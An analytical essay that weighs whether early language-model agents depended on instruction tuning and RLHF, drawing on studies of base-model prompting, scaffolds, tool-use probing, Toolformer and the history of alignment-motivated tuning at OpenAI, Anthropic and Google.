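*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) describes a scaffold from METR's earlier work that had a command for summarising files. When GPT-4 tried to use the command on a web address, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that it could not be used on web addresses. This suits a model that follows instructions, but a base model might learn more from a sample record in which an agent first downloads the page and then summarises it. After many instructions like this have been added, a prompt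 can fit tuned models very well without having become any better for base models.

The same study contains a prompt whose form would suit text prediction. It resembles a technical document about a scaffold:

1. It explains that a program sent this text to a language model, and describes what the program does with the reply.
2. It describes the model's training and calls the model a capable programmer.
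3. It lists the commands and their syntax.
4. In the longer versions, it reproduces a record of another agent's thoughts, commands and results.
5. It ends with an identification number for the current agent and the line "The current task is:", followed by the task.

A base model only has to continue this prompt as a document, without recognising it as a request. After a sample record, the natural continuation is another record in the same format. The description of a capable programmer may also help, since competent commands are more likely to follow it. Kinniment and colleagues rewrote the prompt as a dialogue between a person and an assistant for Claude, which Anthropic had tuned for conversation.

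They used the document version with the released GPT-4, which was instruction-tuned, and a pre-release version. They did not test gpt-4-base, so their results do not show how much this form helps a base model. The results do show that METR knew how to write such a prompt in 2023. METR's account of its 2024 study mentions a demonstration for gpt-4-base but no constrained decoding, and a day or two is little time to try different forms.

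How much this weakens premise 2 depends on what "prerequisite" means. If it means that a base model could not have run a useful agent in 2023, the poorly fitting prompt is a serious objection, because a better one might have worked. If it means that tuning made agents arrive sooner, the work of elicitation is part of what tuning saved. METR similarly notes that further work on the base model's prompt would itself count as elicitation. A developer could start using gpt-4-0613 with a plain description of the task, but would have had to experiment first with gpt-4-base, perhaps again for every new kind of task. That might have taken weeks, but there is no obvious reason it would have taken years.

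Predicting a base model's tool choice from its internal state is another way to separate its ability to choose a tool from its ability to format the call, because the model does not have to write a valid call.

### How much a scaffold can change a score

METR's best scaffold added eight points to GPT-4's score in 2024, a third of what tuning had added. But when METR ran gpt-4-0613 in a version of AutoGPT and in LangChain's implementation of ReAct, both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic agent. METR inferred that small differences in prompting can easily lower performance by accident.

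Rank and colleagues (2026) ran three models, each in its developer's scaffold and in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with many models. They scored the agents on how well they trained small base models. An agent that does nothing scores 7.5%.

| Model | Developer's scaffold | OpenCode | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7% | 7.7% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 14.9% | 3.2 |
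| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% | 17.3% | −0.2 |

The choice of scaffold determined whether GPT-5.1 Codex Max achieved anything at all, but it made no difference for Claude. The middle of the three differences could be chance, since scores varied by a few points between runs and Rank and colleagues ran each model only once in OpenCode. The largest is about half the 25 points that GPT-4 gained from tuning, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

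These models are all instruction-tuned, and a base model's score may depend even more on the scaffold. When Rank and colleagues replaced the chat template with few-shot prompts, their base models' average score rose from 7.5% to 18.1%, with no scaffold and no training.

The largest differences appear when two research groups test the same model on ALFWorld, the household game:

| Model | With ReAct's worked examples | In AgentBench |
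|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 78% of 134 games | 16% of 50 games |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 27% of 60 games | 78% of 50 games |

GPT-4 and text-davinci-002 swapped ranks between the two set-ups. ReAct's prompt gave two examples of the type of task being tested but did not list the permitted actions. AgentBench used a more general prompt and listed the permitted actions at each turn. GPT-4 could apparently make good use of the list, while text-davinci-002 did much better with close examples to imitate. Different samples of games and other set-up details may explain part of the change, but are unlikely to account for 50 or 60 points.

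The reversal shows that testing two models in one scaffold can produce a large gap in either direction, depending on which model the scaffold suits, though both models in that comparison were instruction-tuned. METR otherwise used its basic scaffold with tuned models, and it adjusted only the prompt for gpt-4-base. The 25-point gap between gpt-4-base and gpt-4-0613 is therefore good evidence that tuning made GPT-4 much easier to use as an agent, but weaker evidence about how well the base model could have performed with a scaffold built for it.

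## Whether a base model can be made to use tools without instruction tuning

According to premise 3, only instruction tuning and tool-use fine-tuning supplied what base models lacked. Developers can do tool-use fine-tuning without instruction tuning, as researchers at Meta did in February 2023 when they taught a base model to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. If that kind of training could have produced agents by itself, agents did not depend on RLHF, and premise 4, which credits alignment research with the necessary tuning, is much weaker. There is good evidence that such training is enough for single tool calls, but little evidence that it is enough for long tasks.

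### Tool vectors in base models

A base model may fail to call the right tool because it never links the request to the tool. It may also make the link and then write something a parser cannot use. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried to separate these failures by examining the hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes at each token and from which it derives the probabilities of the next one. Their method has four steps:

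1. For each tool, collect a few requests that call for it, such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?" for a weather tool.
2. Give the model a prompt with one of these requests, and record the hidden state at the last token, just before the tool's name would come.
3. Average the hidden states for each tool. If $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state for the $j$-th of $n$ requests for tool $i$, the average is the tool vector $\bar h_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j h_i^{(j)}$.
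4. For a new request with hidden state $h$, pick the tool whose vector points in the most similar direction, meaning the one with the highest value of

$$\cos(h,\bar h_i)=\frac{h\cdot \bar h_i}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert \bar h_i\rVert}.$$

The model's parameters stay fixed, and the model does not have to write anything. Wu and colleagues compared these readings with the calls the models did write on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark that Rank and colleagues also used. A request there comes with about four candidate functions on average. The figures are the percentage of requests with the right tool:

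| Model | Written by the model | Read from the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 2 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 3 | 75 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 5 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10 | 82 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 92 | 74 |
| Gemma 3 12B, tuned | 95 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 90 | 53 |

The base models' low scores for written calls may still be too high, because the scoring program could count a passing mention of a tool's name as a call. Tuning greatly changed what the models wrote but did not make the right tool easier to read from the hidden state. Tool vectors from the base version of Gemma 3 4B also worked on the tuned version, and vice versa. At two middle layers, the transferred vectors kept between 78% and 93% of the accuracy of the model's own vectors.

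Wu and colleagues caution that the reading may reflect only what the request is about, so it is not clear evidence that the base models had chosen the right tool but failed to write it down. They ran the same procedure with a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a text into a vector. The encoder saw the request but not the list of tools, so it could not have been choosing among them. It still found the right tool 81% of the time, because requests about the same topic, such as the weather, resemble each other.

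A harder test, with ten similar tools to choose from, does not support the stronger conclusion either, because neither base model's hidden state gave more information about the right tool than the encoder's simple comparison of texts. The encoder found the right tool for 75% of requests, compared with 70% for readings from the Llama base model and 47% for readings from the base version of Gemma 3 4B. Readings from the tuned versions reached 77% and 72%, respectively.

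Wu and colleagues also tested whether the hidden state influences the call. To move a model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they added a multiple of $\bar h_b-\bar h_a$ to the hidden state before the model wrote anything. With five tools, this switched the call in 46 of 60 trials for the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 58 of 60 for the 27-billion-parameter base version. Both tuned versions switched every time. But they made the change at the last layer, where it can work simply by raising the score of the first word in the tool's name. Their experiments at earlier layers, which gave some evidence against this explanation, used tuned models.

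### Starting the call for the model

Perhaps the base models only needed help with the format. Wu and colleagues tested this by writing the start of the JSON answer, `{"name": "`, so that the model had only to continue with the function's name. The figures are the percentage of 150 BFCL requests for which the model named the right function:

| Base model | Plain prompt | JSON already started |
|---|---|---|
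| Gemma 3 1B | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 58.0 | 80.0 |

The help made no difference to Gemma. Qwen, a base model of the same size as the larger Gemma, wrote most names correctly without help and did even better with it. Therefore, not all base models are poor at calling tools.

Even Gemma did much better on an easier test. Wu and colleagues listed 15 everyday tools, including `book_flight` and `set_alarm`, and gave the models one request for each, again with the answer already started. The base Gemma 3 4B named the right tool for 10 requests, the Llama base model for 13, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma base model for 14, as many as the tuned Gemma 3 4B. Random guessing would get about one right. These base models could evidently match a plain request to a plainly named tool, so something about BFCL's prompts or functions probably caused the near-zero scores.

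The Qwen base model named the right function 80% of the time in Wu and colleagues' test, which also supports the suspicion that a format mismatch caused its score of zero in Rank and colleagues' test. Wu and colleagues checked only the function name, whereas Rank and colleagues also required correct arguments. Even so, a model that names the right function that often should get some complete calls right.

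Instruction tuning doesn't guarantee that a model acts on the information in its hidden state. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether models call tools only when they need to. They had six models answer questions without tools, then trained a simple classifier to predict from the hidden state which questions each model would get wrong. Given one question that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked the one that needed a tool higher 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

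When the tuned models were instructed to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. Both models described tool calls but rarely wrote a valid one. When a program instead used the classifier's prediction to start the answer with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", the models made 38% fewer calls and lost only 1.7% in accuracy. A scaffold with access to a base model's internal state could use the same technique.

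### The claim that tuning only selects existing abilities

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later tuning teaches it only which format to use with people. OpenAI had suggested something similar about InstructGPT. If the hypothesis is right, a base model already has most of what an agent needs, and a method that needs far fewer resources than InstructGPT's training might bring it out.

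Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on only 1,000 prompts and answers, with no RLHF. They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and 50 from an existing dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves in the uniform style of a helpful assistant. People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, in 65% of cases, compared with 58% for Google's Bard and 43% for GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model that Zhou and colleagues had trained on 52,000 examples.

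LIMA shows that instruction tuning can be done with only 1,000 requests and answers, though not that a base model can do without it. A small team could probably collect such a dataset within weeks, which makes it harder to argue that agents had to wait for RLHF in particular.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and did no tuning. They first measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had a tuned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, answer 1,000 requests. At each position $t$ in an answer, they gave the base version the request and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and recorded the rank $\eta_t$ of the tuned model's next token in the base model's list of likely tokens. On average, $\eta_t$ was 1 at 77.7% of positions, meaning that both models would have chosen the same token, and between 1 and 3 at 92.2%.

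The models disagreed mostly on stylistic tokens, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and on apologies and warnings. They disagreed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. The base model would also have chosen most of the factual words, such as the name of a dog breed.

Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL, a prompt with general instructions and three example requests with answers in the style of ChatGPT. Each answer acknowledges the question, goes through the points in order and ends with a summary. They tested the prompt on 1,000 requests from nine datasets and scored the answers for qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and depth. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b matched or surpassed their official tuned versions.

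URIAL uses the same three examples for every request, whereas ReAct needed examples that matched the task. If three unrelated examples can get a base model to respond to any request, the strongest argument for instruction tuning no longer holds, at least for single answers and for base models of late 2023. OpenAI had tried a similar prefix with GPT-3, but it worked less well.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that these experiments show only that superficial methods can achieve alignment to some degree, without measuring how much of what tuning does is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis itself is too vague. Its supporters cite different quantities as evidence: how few examples a model needs, how few of its parameters have to change, and how well prompts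 work without training. Terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" also lack precise definitions, so critics can attack a version of the hypothesis that its supporters never meant.

### From single answers to long tasks

In Lin and colleagues' measurement, the base model always continued from the tuned model's text, so it never had to build on its own mistakes. In an agent scaffold, a base model's errors stay in the prompt, and past errors make further ones more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found for several tuned models.

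The rare differences between the two versions may also matter more in a scaffold than in an essay. AutoGPT's replies were about 250 tokens long. At the rate Lin and colleagues measured, about 20 of those tokens would fall outside the base model's three most likely tokens. A missing "However" does little harm to an answer about dogs, but the first few tokens of an agent's reply can determine whether it is a command or the start of a conversation, and the two versions differed most on those early tokens. A scaffold can supply them itself, as Wu and colleagues did when they started the JSON, though this worked for Qwen but not for Gemma.

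Small differences in reliability also compound over a run. Zhou and colleagues judged that 88% of a sample of 50 LIMA answers met the prompt's requirements. At that rate, ten independent steps would all succeed only 28% of the time. A base model could therefore seem equal to a tuned one on single answers and still do much worse on long tasks.

LIMA, however, could hold a coherent conversation over several turns even though its 1,000 training examples contained none. Adding 30 example conversations improved its conversations dramatically. So the model already had some ability to keep track of an exchange, and very few examples were enough to strengthen it. Mistakes matter less in conversation than in a scaffold, though, because a person can steer the model back on course. GPT-4's base model still completed only 5% of the tasks when METR gave it a demonstration of an agent at work, an approach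 similar to URIAL's.

### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a base model to call tools without any instruction tuning or large-scale human labelling. They used GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a question-answering system and a translator. Their idea was that a tool call is useful if its result makes the next words of a text easier to predict. Ordinary web pages can then show the model when to use a tool:

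1. The researchers write a prompt for each tool, with a few examples of passages that have tool calls inserted. They add a passage from the web and compute, for each position in it, how likely GPT-J is to start a call there. They keep the most likely positions.
2. GPT-J writes several possible calls for each position.
3. A program executes the calls and collects the results.
4. A filter discards the calls that do not help with prediction.
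5. The researchers insert the remaining calls and their results into the passages, and fine-tune GPT-J on them with the same next-token objective as in pre-training.

For the filter, let $L_i(z)$ be GPT-J's prediction loss on the tokens that follow position $i$ when the text $z$ comes before the passage. The loss counts only the next five tokens, with the nearest weighted most heavily. Let $c$ be a call, $r$ its result and $\varepsilon$ an empty text. The filter keeps the call if

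$$\min\big(L_i(\varepsilon),\,L_i(c)\big)-L_i(c,r)\ \ge\ \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. The call and its result must together improve prediction by at least $\tau$ compared with both no call at all and the call without its result. The second comparison matters because a well-worded question can give away part of the answer.

In a passage about the Nile, GPT-J inserted a question about the river's length just before the number. The answer, 6,853 km, lowered the loss by 2.08. In a medical text that mentioned "85 patients (23%)", GPT-J pointlessly divided 85 by 23, which raised the loss slightly. The filter is sometimes wrong. For an advertisement about a "fast train to success", GPT-J looked up a song called *Fast Train*, and this useless search lowered the loss by 0.92, more than a helpful translation did in another passage.

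Schick and colleagues then described tasks to the model in words, without worked examples. GPT-3 in this table is the original base model. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Completing facts (T-REx) | Maths problems (ASDiv) | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Date questions (Dateset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 31.9 | 7.5 | 43.9 | 3.9 |
| Toolformer with tools disabled | 34.9 | 14.8 | 46.7 | 5.9 |
| Toolformer | 53.5 | 40.4 | 48.8 | 27.3 |
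| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 39.8 | 14.0 | 65.9 | 0.8 |

Toolformer beat GPT-3, a base model about 25 times its size, on three of these four tests. It lost on trivia, where GPT-3's greater knowledge helped more than Toolformer's simple search engine. The scoring was lenient: on maths problems, for instance, the first number in the output counted as the answer, so the models did not have to format their answers cleanly.

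The decoding program also encouraged tool use by starting a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens. When the program started a call only if that token was the most likely, Toolformer called a tool for 40.3% of the T-REx questions instead of 98.1%. Its score fell from 53.5% to 47.8%, still well above GPT-J's. The training had therefore taught the model something about when to call tools.

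Toolformer disproves the claim that a model needs general instruction tuning before it can use tools. It is consistent with premise 3 as worded, because the premise also allows for tool-use fine-tuning. A month before AutoGPT appeared, Toolformer showed that such fine-tuning could begin from a base model and a handful of examples for each tool. TALM (2022) had already used a similar approach with a calculator and a search engine, although it fine-tuned its model for particular tasks.

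Toolformer was not an agent, however. Schick and colleagues allowed at most one call per question because the model might otherwise keep calling tools without ever answering. Toolformer also could not use one tool's result as the input to another, because the method generates each call independently and the training text therefore contained no chains of calls. To find a flight to Oslo next Friday, an agent must look up today's date and then search for flights on the right day. Given a flight search tool, Toolformer could have done either step, but not both in sequence. It could not refine a search that returned nothing useful, either.

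Toolformer met two of the six requirements that a scaffold places on a model, producing readable output and stopping after a call. It could also take on short tasks from a description. Its training did not address holding a goal, recovering from errors or recognising that a long task is finished. Ordinary web text would be a poor source for learning these skills, since it rarely records someone working through a task step by step with tools.

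The method yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents, and small changes in the wording of a question could determine whether the model called a tool. In tests with smaller models, the benefit appeared only at around 775 million parameters, a low threshold that GPT-2 had passed in 2019.

### Training base models on trajectories and rewards

To learn long tasks, a model needs examples or rewards that cover them. In an early case of training on examples, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned small PaLM models on 3,000 ReAct trajectories. Hu and colleagues report that FireAct (2023) extended this approach to smaller open models and found substantial improvements, and that WebCPM trained models on records of people browsing the web. They add that a later project, AgentTuning, drew attention to the risk that such training weakens a model's general reasoning.

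The source of the trajectories matters for premise 3. Yao and colleagues generated theirs with a large PaLM base model, so instruction tuning played no part at any stage. Later projects, such as ToolAlpaca, often used training data from stronger models. If the stronger model is instruction-tuned, a base model trained on its trajectories gets some of the benefit of instruction tuning indirectly, so its success does not show that agents could have developed without instruction tuning.

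Reinforcement learning can do without example trajectories, because the model learns from its own attempts. But it needs some of those attempts to succeed. Suppose that a model completes a task with probability $p$, and that training makes 16 independent attempts. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}.$$

If a base model completes a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is $1-(1-p)^{16}$. This is 56% for $p=0.05$, the success rate of GPT-4's base version in METR's tests, and 15% for $p=0.01$. If the model never succeeds, reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce. A 5% average can also mean that the model often completes a few easy tasks and never completes the rest. Reinforcement learning would then make no progress on most tasks until the model had learned enough from the easy ones.

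Instruction tuning is one way to raise the success rate $p$ before reinforcement learning begins. A builder could also put worked examples in the prompt, start the tool call for the model, or fine-tune briefly on a few trajectories. All these measures can be temporary, so a base model with a low but positive success rate might eventually become a good agent through reinforcement learning with their help.

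Hu and colleagues report that one such project, Search-R1, trained models to combine reasoning with web searches, and that this produced more effective searching than imitation did. The result favours reinforcement learning over supervised training on fixed examples, but it is little evidence of whether the starting model needs instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues date the rise of such projects to 2024, too late to have supplied the model for AutoGPT. In 2023 the realistic alternatives to an instruction-tuned model were prompting, constrained decoding and supervised fine-tuning on trajectories.

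### Agent data in pre-training

Since then the meaning of "base model" has changed. Developers now often end pre-training with mid-training, a phase of training on selected data that may include instructions and records of agents at work. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing trend towards including agent data in pre-training, which it defines as all training before post-training. It cites three studies from 2025 that found this improved the resulting agents, including the technical report on Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*.

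Developers who add such data want to know whether it is working before they pay for post-training. They can test a base model on complete agent tasks, as METR and Yao and colleagues did, but GPT-4's 5% shows how little they might learn. Qin and colleagues go too far when they call such tests infeasible on the grounds that base models struggle with complex instructions and many turns.

APTBench instead cuts successful trajectories into separate questions. The base model sees a task and its first $T$ steps, and must pick the best plan for the next step from several options or write the next command itself. Most questions come with three worked examples. The benchmark has nearly 6,000 questions on software engineering and on deep research, in which an agent searches the web and writes up its findings. These are some of the results, in per cent:

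| Base model | Writes the exact next set-up command | Software average | Research average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 9.5 | 22.7 | 25.1 |
| SmolLM3, 3B | 20.5 | 24.3 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 31.6 | 38.8 | 40.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 109B | 36.1 | 34.9 | 43.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 106B | 39.5 | 41.9 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671B | 42.1 | 50.0 | 66.4 |
| Kimi K2, 1T | 40.7 | 52.6 | 53.1 |

The task in the first column is the closest to what a scaffold requires. The model reads the commands used so far to set up a piece of software and writes the next one, which must match the original exactly. The best base models did this about 40% of the time. Their real ability is probably higher, because an equally good command with different wording counts as wrong. But the model always continues from a correct record, so the test doesn't measure how well it would handle its own mistakes.

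Base models' scores on APTBench tracked how well their tuned versions later did on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but their scores on general tests did not. Six models with nearly identical scores on a test of general knowledge differed by 30 points on the repairs after tuning. This fits the hypothesis that post-training mostly brings out what a base model can already do, although some of that ability may come from agent data that developers added before post-training.

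Qin and colleagues believe that agent data explains most of the gaps between models of similar size. Qwen3-4B's software score is 59% higher than SmolLM3's, and GLM-4.5-Air's is 20% higher than Llama 4 Scout's. The explanation is plausible, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of agent data, since the models also differ in the amount and quality of their other training data. A proper test would train the same model twice, with and without agent data.

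Format problems can also distort these results. The largest GLM-4.5 scored zero at writing the next command in bug-fixing tasks, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. The larger model almost certainly could write commands, since it wrote 43% of the set-up commands correctly.

The base version of Qwen3-4B, which called tools well in Wu and colleagues' tests, is also the best of the small models in this table. Its pre-training may have included instructions or tool calls. If so, its success is not evidence that a model can use tools without such training. Even developers who don't deliberately add agent data now train on web text that includes AutoGPT prompts, ReAct trajectories and ChatGPT conversations. PaLM's training text, from before April 2022, could not have contained any of these.

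Failures of recent base models are somewhat more informative about base models in 2022. Gemma 3's base models were trained on later web data with later methods, and still wrote almost no correct calls on BFCL. An older model of that size would probably have done no better with the same prompts. But those Gemma models have at most 12 billion parameters, and PaLM had 540 billion, so their failure does not show what the largest base models of 2022 could have done.

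The most relevant evidence therefore comes from models of the period, such as PaLM, GPT-J and GPT-4's base version. No experiment on these models tested whether a large base model trained on varied trajectories could pursue open-ended goals like those of AutoGPT's users. That approach would have been the strongest alternative to instruction tuning in 2023, and whether it would have worked is still a matter of judgement.

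## Who developed instruction and tool-use tuning, and why

According to Premise 4, the tuning that early agents relied on came substantially from alignment research. This is largely true of RLHF, because alignment researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did most of the work of applying it to large language models. It is only partly true of supervised instruction tuning. OpenAI's alignment researchers had made a version available to customers by January 2021, but Google and several academic groups published their own within the year for reasons other than alignment. Tool calls came mostly from people who wanted better chatbots or products.

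The motives researchers give in their papers are imperfect evidence of why they did the work, because one project can serve several purposes and researchers choose which to mention. Which team did the work and who used the result also matter.

### Human preferences at OpenAI, 2019–2020

RLHF began outside language, when researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Contractors read four continuations of a text and picked the best. After the model was tuned on 5,000 such choices about style, people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

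Summaries were harder, and a model trained on 60,000 choices learned mainly to copy whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the contractors seem to have rewarded it because they could check copied sentences quickly.

OpenAI's researchers called the work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". On the capability side, imitation alone does not correct the mistakes a model makes when it continues its own text, and no simple formula defines a good conversation. On the safety side, proposals for supervising advanced AI, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge, require people and models to communicate in ordinary language.

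Ziegler and colleagues list earlier projects that used human ratings to train translation and dialogue systems. At the same time, Böhm and colleagues fitted a reward function to human judgements of summaries and optimised it with reinforcement learning. The penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, which OpenAI later used for InstructGPT, came from Jaques and colleagues' work on generating music and dialogue. OpenAI's project differed mainly in using larger models and a wider range of tasks.

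A year later, OpenAI's Reflection team, led by Paul Christiano, returned to summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained their contractors more closely and collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation. The team wrote that "longer-term concerns" about misaligned AI had partly motivated the methods.

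In both projects, each model learned a particular task rather than how to follow instructions in general, so a scaffold could not have used it to carry out a new task.

### WebGPT

In December 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI turned GPT-3 into something close to an agent. For *WebGPT* (2021), they built a text-only web browser and trained GPT-3 to answer questions with it. At each step, the model received information including the question and the visible part of the current page, and replied with one command, such as to search, follow a link, scroll or save a quotation. When it finished browsing, it wrote an answer with references.

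Contractors supplied about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between answers. Nakano and colleagues used them in three ways:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the commands in the demonstrations.
2. They trained a reward model on the comparisons.
3. They either trained the imitating model further by reinforcement learning, or had it attempt each question up to 64 times and let the reward model pick the best answer.

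People preferred the best system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Answers picked from 64 attempts beat those of the model trained only by imitation in 68% of comparisons, while answers from a model trained further with reinforcement learning beat them in only 58%. So imitation taught GPT-3 to operate the browser, and human preferences mostly helped to choose among finished attempts.

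The researchers wrote that they collected demonstrations because a pre-trained model would not know the format of valid commands and so could not use the browser. Yao and colleagues later avoided this problem by putting worked examples in PaLM's prompt, though their tool was simpler, with three commands.

WebGPT was closely connected to alignment research. Nakano and colleagues credit Christiano and Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, with suggesting the project. Jacob Hilton, one of its four leaders, wrote in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* that he wanted practice on a small version of the alignment problem, because a model that makes a false statement it could have avoided is failing to do what people want. He thought a version of WebGPT built purely for capabilities would have focused much less on human feedback.

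Hilton also considered the risks that more truthful models would be worth more money, which could draw investment into larger ones, and that WebGPT might encourage research on models that act on the internet. He took the second concern seriously but found the case for it weak, partly because early work could expose problems while the stakes were low. WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links. Nakano and colleagues still wrote that the burden of proving web access safe should grow with a model's capabilities.

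### InstructGPT as research and product

InstructGPT reached customers before most of the research on instruction tuning appeared. In January 2021, OpenAI deployed an early version that Ouyang and colleagues describe as trained only on demonstrations. Some of its training prompts were based on uses that people described when applying for access to GPT-3. Prospective customers therefore influenced the training from the beginning, even though an alignment team carried it out.

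OpenAI tried the models with selected customers during 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*, and made them the default in its paid service on 27 January 2022. In its announcement, OpenAI said they were much better than GPT-3 at following users' intentions, and were more truthful and less toxic. Its main evidence was that contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Jan Leike explained the reasoning behind the method to Axios: "To get to what humans want, [you] have to get humans in the system."

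Ouyang and colleagues wanted to test alignment techniques on a system with real users, hoping that RLHF would become part of methods for controlling AI more capable than people. They acknowledge that companies routinely fine-tune models on human data, but say that companies do so to improve performance on their own use case, whereas InstructGPT was meant to advance the alignment of general-purpose models.

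The same paper makes a commercial case. It measures computation in petaflop/s-days, where one unit is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day:

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pre-training | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| InstructGPT's reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. The same figures could have justified the project to a manager with no interest in alignment.

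The models OpenAI sold differed somewhat from those in the paper. OpenAI said it trained the January 2022 versions on the same human feedback by a slightly different method. The later text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate examples, so alignment researchers were responsible for a widely used supervised model as well as for RLHF.

### Assistants at Anthropic and DeepMind

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, stated an alignment motive from the start. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted to make a general text assistant "helpful, honest, and harmless". They argued that researchers should try to align existing models, because success would provide a baseline for work on stronger ones and persistent failure would reveal the hardest problems.

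They began without fine-tuning. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, 4,600 words in all, and put these in front of the user's request. This was enough to get base models of up to 52 billion parameters to behave like an assistant. To avoid sending the long prompt every time, they trained a model to behave as though it were there. If $C$ is the prompt and $X$ the text that follows, this training minimises

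$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

which measures how far the new model's probabilities without the prompt, $p_\theta(X)$, are from the original model's probabilities with it, $p_0(X\mid C)$. The method needs no human ratings, and it worked better than fine-tuning directly on the 14 conversations.

Askell and colleagues still expected prompts to have serious limits. A prompted model might only imitate an honest assistant and, for example, wrongly imply that it could book a flight. They therefore also compared imitation with learning from preferences. Learning from preferences helped when answers ranged from poor to excellent, as with summaries, but made little difference when answers were either right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. Many agent tasks have right or wrong outcomes, so RLHF's advantage in conversation may not extend to them.

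In April 2022 Anthropic published an assistant trained with RLHF. DeepMind followed in September with Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences and on people's judgements about whether it had broken particular rules. Sparrow could also search Google and show the evidence for its answers. DeepMind presented it as research on safer and more useful dialogue, but the search feature would also be useful in any commercial chatbot.

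### FLAN, T0 and Natural Instructions

Other researchers turned to instruction tuning because language models performed poorly on zero-shot prompts. In April 2021, a group including the Allen Institute for AI released Natural Instructions, a dataset for testing whether a model could learn new tasks from the kind of written instructions that crowd workers receive.

Google's FLAN followed in September, described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021). The team hoped that better performance without examples in the prompt would open language models to a broader audience. They took 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation and judging film reviews, and wrote ten templates for each to turn its entries into requests. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on the mixture. To test the model on unfamiliar types of task, they sorted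 the datasets into 12 groups by type and left the whole group being tested out of training.

FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets without examples in the prompt. Its fine-tuning took about 60 hours on 128 Google-designed processor cores. Models trained on the same data without the instructions did substantially worse on new tasks, so the instructions themselves mattered.

Wei and colleagues considered their base model unsuitable for plain instructions and tested it with GPT-3-style prompts instead, which supports premise 2. But tuning improved performance on only three of seven tasks that involve completing a sentence or paragraph. Instructions add little to these tasks because a base model already completes text.

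FLAN's instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but helped the versions with 68 and 137 billion. This may partly explain why several groups took up instruction tuning in 2021, soon after models that large became available. Large models are not always necessary, though, since InstructGPT's smallest model had 1.3 billion parameters and followed instructions well.

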